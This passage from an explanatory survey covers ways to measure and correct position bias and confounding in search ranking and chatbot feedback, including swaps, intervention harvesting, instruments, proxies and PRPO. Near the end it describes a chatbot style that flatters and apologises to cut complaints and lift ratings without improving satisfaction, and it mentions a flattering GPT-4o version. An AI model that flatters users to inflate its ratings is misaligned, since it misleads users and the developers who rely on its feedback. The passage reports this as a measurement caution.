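Swapping results means that some users see a worse result at the top. Joachims and colleagues point out that the swaps need to cover only a small part of the traffic, since the clicks used for training can come from ordinary searches. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) describes a consumer marketplace where engineers swapped random pairs of results in the live product. They used the resulting estimates of position bias to correct the past click rates that their models took as inputs, which improved the models even before any training with IPS. They also found that colleagues trusted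 the results more easily because randomisation is simple.

Chen and colleagues reduce the number of swaps by making only those needed to link positions that the log leaves unconnected. They also show which swaps need the least data. If a page of relevance r appears in two positions with examination probabilities θ₁ and θ₂, the number of appearances needed for a given precision is proportional to

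1/(rθ₁) + 1/(rθ₂) − 2

For a page with a relevance of 0.8 in positions that users examine 80% and 50% of the time, this is about 2. For a page with a relevance of 0.2 in positions that users examine 80% and 10% of the time, it is about 54, so the experiment would take 26 times as many appearances. The formula uses the quantities the experiment is meant to measure, so a company would have to start from rough guesses.

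Random swaps measure how position affects clicks, but interpreting that effect as attention still requires a user model. In the earlier example of trust bias, users examine second place half as often as first. Moving a page with a relevance of 0.2 from first to second place would cut its click rate from 0.58 to 0.13, a drop of 78%. For a page with a relevance of 0.5, the rate would fall from 0.70 to 0.25, a drop of 64%. Neither matches the true 50% drop in examination. However, the position-based model predicts the same percentage drop for every page, so a company that compares different kinds of pages can discover that the model is wrong.

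### Reusing past experiments

Companies regularly run A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product. In *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*, Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2018) use past tests of ranking systems in place of swaps, a method they call intervention harvesting. If one ranker puts a page first for a query and another puts it third, choosing the ranker at random in effect randomizes the page's position.

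The method adjusts for differences in how many searches each ranker handled. Suppose ranker 1 handles 3,000 searches and puts a page first, where it gets 1,800 clicks, while ranker 2 handles 1,000 and puts it second, where it gets 300. The click rates are 0.6 and 0.3, so users examine second place half as often as first. The same query doesn't have to occur twice, because the company can work out where the other ranker would have put the page.

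Agarwal and colleagues compared harvesting with random swaps on a search engine for scientific articles. They collected about 53,000 queries over eleven weeks and used half for each method. The two methods gave similar estimates of examination at every position, but harvesting had narrower confidence intervals. Harvesting benefited because the three rankers differed so much, with all three putting a page in the same position only 7% of the time. In a second test, on Google Drive's search, the two rankers showed the same top five results for 75% of queries. Harvesting's estimates were still close to those from swaps, while those from Regression-EM, which estimates relevance and examination together, were much further away.

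These tests show that harvesting can replace deliberate swaps, but they don't show that the position-based model is right, because both methods assume it. *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (2018) relaxes the model by letting attention vary with the context of a search.

Harvesting also requires the choice of ranker to be unrelated to the query and to what the user wants. An A/B test guarantees this, but a log in which pages moved for unknown reasons does not, and the estimates that Hager and colleagues harvested from Baidu's log have this weakness. Suppose a search engine puts a page first for users who have an 80% chance of wanting it and third for users who have a 40% chance. If users always examine first place and examine third place half the time, the click rates are 0.8 and 0.2. Harvesting would then give an examination rate of a quarter for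 third place instead of half, and IPS would give third-place clicks twice the correct weight.

### Instruments

An experiment can be informative about position even if its purpose was something else. An instrumental variable is a factor that changes the cause of interest and affects the outcome only through that cause. If a randomised experiment is the instrument, then

effect of moving one place = (change in click rate) / (change in average position)

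For example, if an experiment moves an ad up two places on average and raises its click rate by 0.2 percentage points, each place adds 0.1 points.

Friedberg, Rajkumar and colleagues (2022) applied this at LinkedIn in *Causal Estimation of Position Bias in Recommender Systems Using Marketplace Instruments*. Most ranking experiments there changed the predictions of what users would like, which mixes the effect of position with that of relevance, so they chose experiments on the other side of the market. For ads, they used a test of a new method for setting advertisers' bids. For the page that suggests people to connect with, they used tests that changed the weight given to whether the other person would accept.

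For one ad campaign, moving up a place raised the probability of a click by 0.07 percentage points, about 12% of the baseline. An ordinary regression estimated 0.04 points. For suggested connections, the instrumental estimate was a 3.8 to 6.3 point increase in the chance of an invitation, compared with 0.5 points from regression. Confounding by relevance alone would make the regression overstate the effect of position, so the gap must have another source, such as differences between viewers or a flaw in the instrument.

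This approach has no further effect on users, since the experiments have already taken place, and LinkedIn's ads business runs at least 50 suitable ones a year. But randomisation doesn't guarantee that the experiment affects clicks only by moving the ad. A new bidding method might also change which other ads appear nearby. The estimates also assume that every place is worth the same amount, and they apply only to campaigns whose ads the experiment moved. The bidding test had no significant effect on the position of 43% of campaigns.

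A chatbot company could use the design of its rating button as an instrument. In the earlier example of two app versions with different buttons, satisfaction was between 45% and 84% if both groups of users were equally satisfied. Assigning the versions at random would make that assumption true by design, unless the button itself pleases or annoys people. The result would still be a range, because some users don't rate in either version.

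### Proxies for a hidden factor

If a company can't randomise, it may have recorded traces of the hidden factor. Suppose users in a hurry tend to get short answers and are also harder to satisfy. The log doesn't show who is in a hurry, but it shows whether the prompt has typing errors and whether the user's previous visit was short. Among users who got long answers, it contains these figures:

| | Previous visit was short | Satisfied |
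|---|---|---|
| Prompt has typing errors | 40% | 64% |
| Prompt has no typing errors | 25% | 76% |

The groups differ by 15 points in short visits and 12 points in satisfaction, so satisfaction falls by 0.8 points for each extra point of short visits. Among all users, including those who got short answers, 45% had a short previous visit. Extending this linear trend from 40% to 45% short visits gives a satisfaction rate of 60% if everyone got long answers. The raw rate for long answers would be higher because unhurried users are overrepresented among the people who got them. It would be 72% if a third of those prompts contain errors.

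The calculation is exact if users are either hurried or not, and if the two proxies are related to each other, to satisfaction and to answer length only through hurry. It would fail if typing errors themselves led to worse answers. The share of short visits must also differ between the two rows, or there would be no line to extend.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) applies the same principle to a series of decisions. In one example, a doctor chooses treatments using symptoms missing from the medical records. The method recovers the expected reward of each action from observable proxies, provided that a matrix version of the condition that the rows must differ holds. Proxies need no experiment, but the analyst has to know enough about the hidden factor to justify using them.

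### Assigning prompts at random

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the gold standard for collecting comparisons between answers as assigning prompts and answers at random to a representative group of people. In the earlier example of medical experts, this would reduce the experts' share of judges from 90% to 10%, and support for the technical answer from 74% to the correct 26%.

Random assignment can also address bias from the position of answers on the page. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mention that people may systematically value the answer on the left more highly. If each answer has an equal chance of appearing on the left, this bias won't consistently favour either one.

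The disadvantage is that people judge answers to questions they didn't ask. Someone who needs a recipe knows whether an answer helped, while a randomly assigned judge has to imagine the need, as do the experts who label search results. Even the person who asked may be unable to check an answer about medicine or code. A company could compromise by letting people rate answers to their own prompts and occasionally asking them to rate answers to someone else's. That would add some of the mismatched prompts and goals that improved the reward models in the earlier experiment on helpfulness and harmlessness.

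Randomisation also doesn't remove differences in people's tastes. The 26% is an unbiased estimate of the average preference, but a chatbot that follows it would give most experts an answer they like less. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend estimating preferences for subgroups as well. They also suggest choosing pairs of answers deliberately, to vary features that normally occur together, such as completeness and length.

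### Changing how annotators choose

A developer can try to get people to choose the way a preference model assumes, rather than look for a model that fits their choices better. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox, Booth and Stone tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught participants the rewards in a game about a delivery vehicle and asked them to compare pairs of short routes. They tried to steer participants towards judging by either partial return (total reward) or regret (shortfall from the best decisions).

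They tried three interventions. The first displayed the partial return or regret of each route, which requires the developer to already know the rewards. The second taught people to calculate these quantities. The third changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table shows whether people's choices fitted the intended model better than a control group's did.

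| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 39–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No clear change |
| Changing the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Not significant |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the effect of the question as relatively small. The effect can also be hard to predict. In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question meant to make people consider where a route leads instead moved their choices significantly towards the regret model. Training people in regret may have failed to carry over to a new game because the calculation tired them, though the control group's choices were already close to the regret model.

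A better fit didn't always lead to better reward functions. People trained to judge by partial return did so, but the reward functions learned from their choices were worse than those learned from the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identification problem with partial return described earlier, which can leave the rewards undetermined even when the user model is true.

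It is also unclear whether such answers still express what people want. The researchers gave participants the rewards, so the study shows how people turn known rewards into choices, not whether their answers still reflect their own wishes after the training. In the earlier example of a vague request, an annotator who would rather get a clarifying question might still say that a guess has the better immediate outcome. That answer is useful as a report about immediate outcomes, but it would mislead a developer who treated it as the annotator's overall preference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of judgment, which can differ. For example, winning a lottery is a better outcome than losing, but buying the ticket may still be a bad decision.

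### Limiting the damage from a wrong user model

A company can also accept that its user model may be wrong and limit how much harm this could do. Earlier work on safe ranking maximised a cautious estimate of the new ranker's performance:

estimated performance − penalty for differing from the deployed ranker

The penalty shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of searches. If the user model is right, the new ranker's true performance is, with a chosen probability, at least as high as the penalized estimate. If the model is wrong, more data reduce the penalty but not the bias, leaving a smaller margin of error around a biased estimate. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) also stresses that the guarantee fails if users depart from the assumed click model.

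Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2024), in *Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, replace the penalty with a limit on how much the ranker can gain from moving any page. Let r be a page's estimated contribution in its old position, and let w be the weight that the performance measure gives to a position. Their method, proximal ranking policy optimisation (PRPO), maximises the sum over all pages of

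r × min(new w / old w, upper limit) if r is positive

r × max(new w / old w, lower limit) if r is negative

Under discounted cumulative gain, the first three positions have weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.5. Moving a page from third to second place multiplies its weight by 1.26, and moving it to first place doubles it. If the multiplier is capped at 1.25, both moves count as 1.25, so there is no gain from moving the page past second place, however many clicks it has received.

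Gupta and colleagues prove that, for any loss a company is willing to accept, some choice of limits keeps the change in performance within it, whatever users do. They prove this by setting both limits to 1, which makes the old ranking the best one, so performance doesn't change. This shows that a company can be safe by changing nothing, but not how far performance could fall with looser limits. A stricter rule would limit the fall. If no page could lose more than 20% of its weight, performance could fall by at most 20%, because performance is the sum of each page's weight times its relevance. But under that rule the top page could never move, because second place has 37% less weight. PRPO allows larger moves and only removes the reward for them.

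The evidence for looser limits comes from simulated clicks on three public datasets. When users followed the assumed model, an ordinary doubly robust ranker trained on fewer than about 100,000 searches did much worse than the deployed ranker. PRPO matched the deployed ranker within about 500 searches and eventually did as well as the doubly robust method. Gupta and colleagues then simulated hostile users, who clicked with probability one minus the model's prediction. With fixed limits, PRPO's performance fell by at most about 10%, 12% and 20% on the three datasets. The method with the shrinking penalty got drastically worse as data accumulated.

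These two results come from different versions of PRPO. The version that eventually matched the doubly robust method loosens its limits as data accumulate, until they disappear. Its protection against a wrong user model disappears with them, just as the penalty does. The other version's fixed limits withstood hostile users, but they also restrict how much a ranker can improve when the user model is right.

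### What a live test establishes

A company can run an A/B test to find out whether a new ranker or chatbot is better on a chosen measure. Random assignment makes the two groups of users alike on average, so the difference in, say, how many return the next day is an unbiased estimate of the new system's effect. This requires no theory of why people click. The test does expose some users to a system that may be worse, which is a reason to use limits like PRPO's before running it.

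Users in one group must not affect users in the other. Friedberg and colleagues give an example from LinkedIn, where if someone in one group sends an invitation to someone in the other, the recipient has no reason to send one back. A short test may also miss effects that take months to appear.

Even a perfect test measures only the outcome the company chose. Suppose a new chatbot style apologises so politely that dissatisfied users complain half as often, but satisfies no one who wasn't satisfied before:

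| Per 1,000 answers | Old style | New style |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 600 | 600 |
| Thumbs-up | 120 | 120 |
| Thumbs-down | 160 | 80 |
| Positive share of ratings | 43% | 60% |

The test would correctly show that the new style raises the positive share of ratings by 17 points. Following up with a random sample of silent users in both groups would reveal that satisfaction hadn't changed. But a follow-up can't establish that satisfaction is the right goal. Silent users of the flattering version of GPT-4o, for example, might sincerely have said that they liked it.
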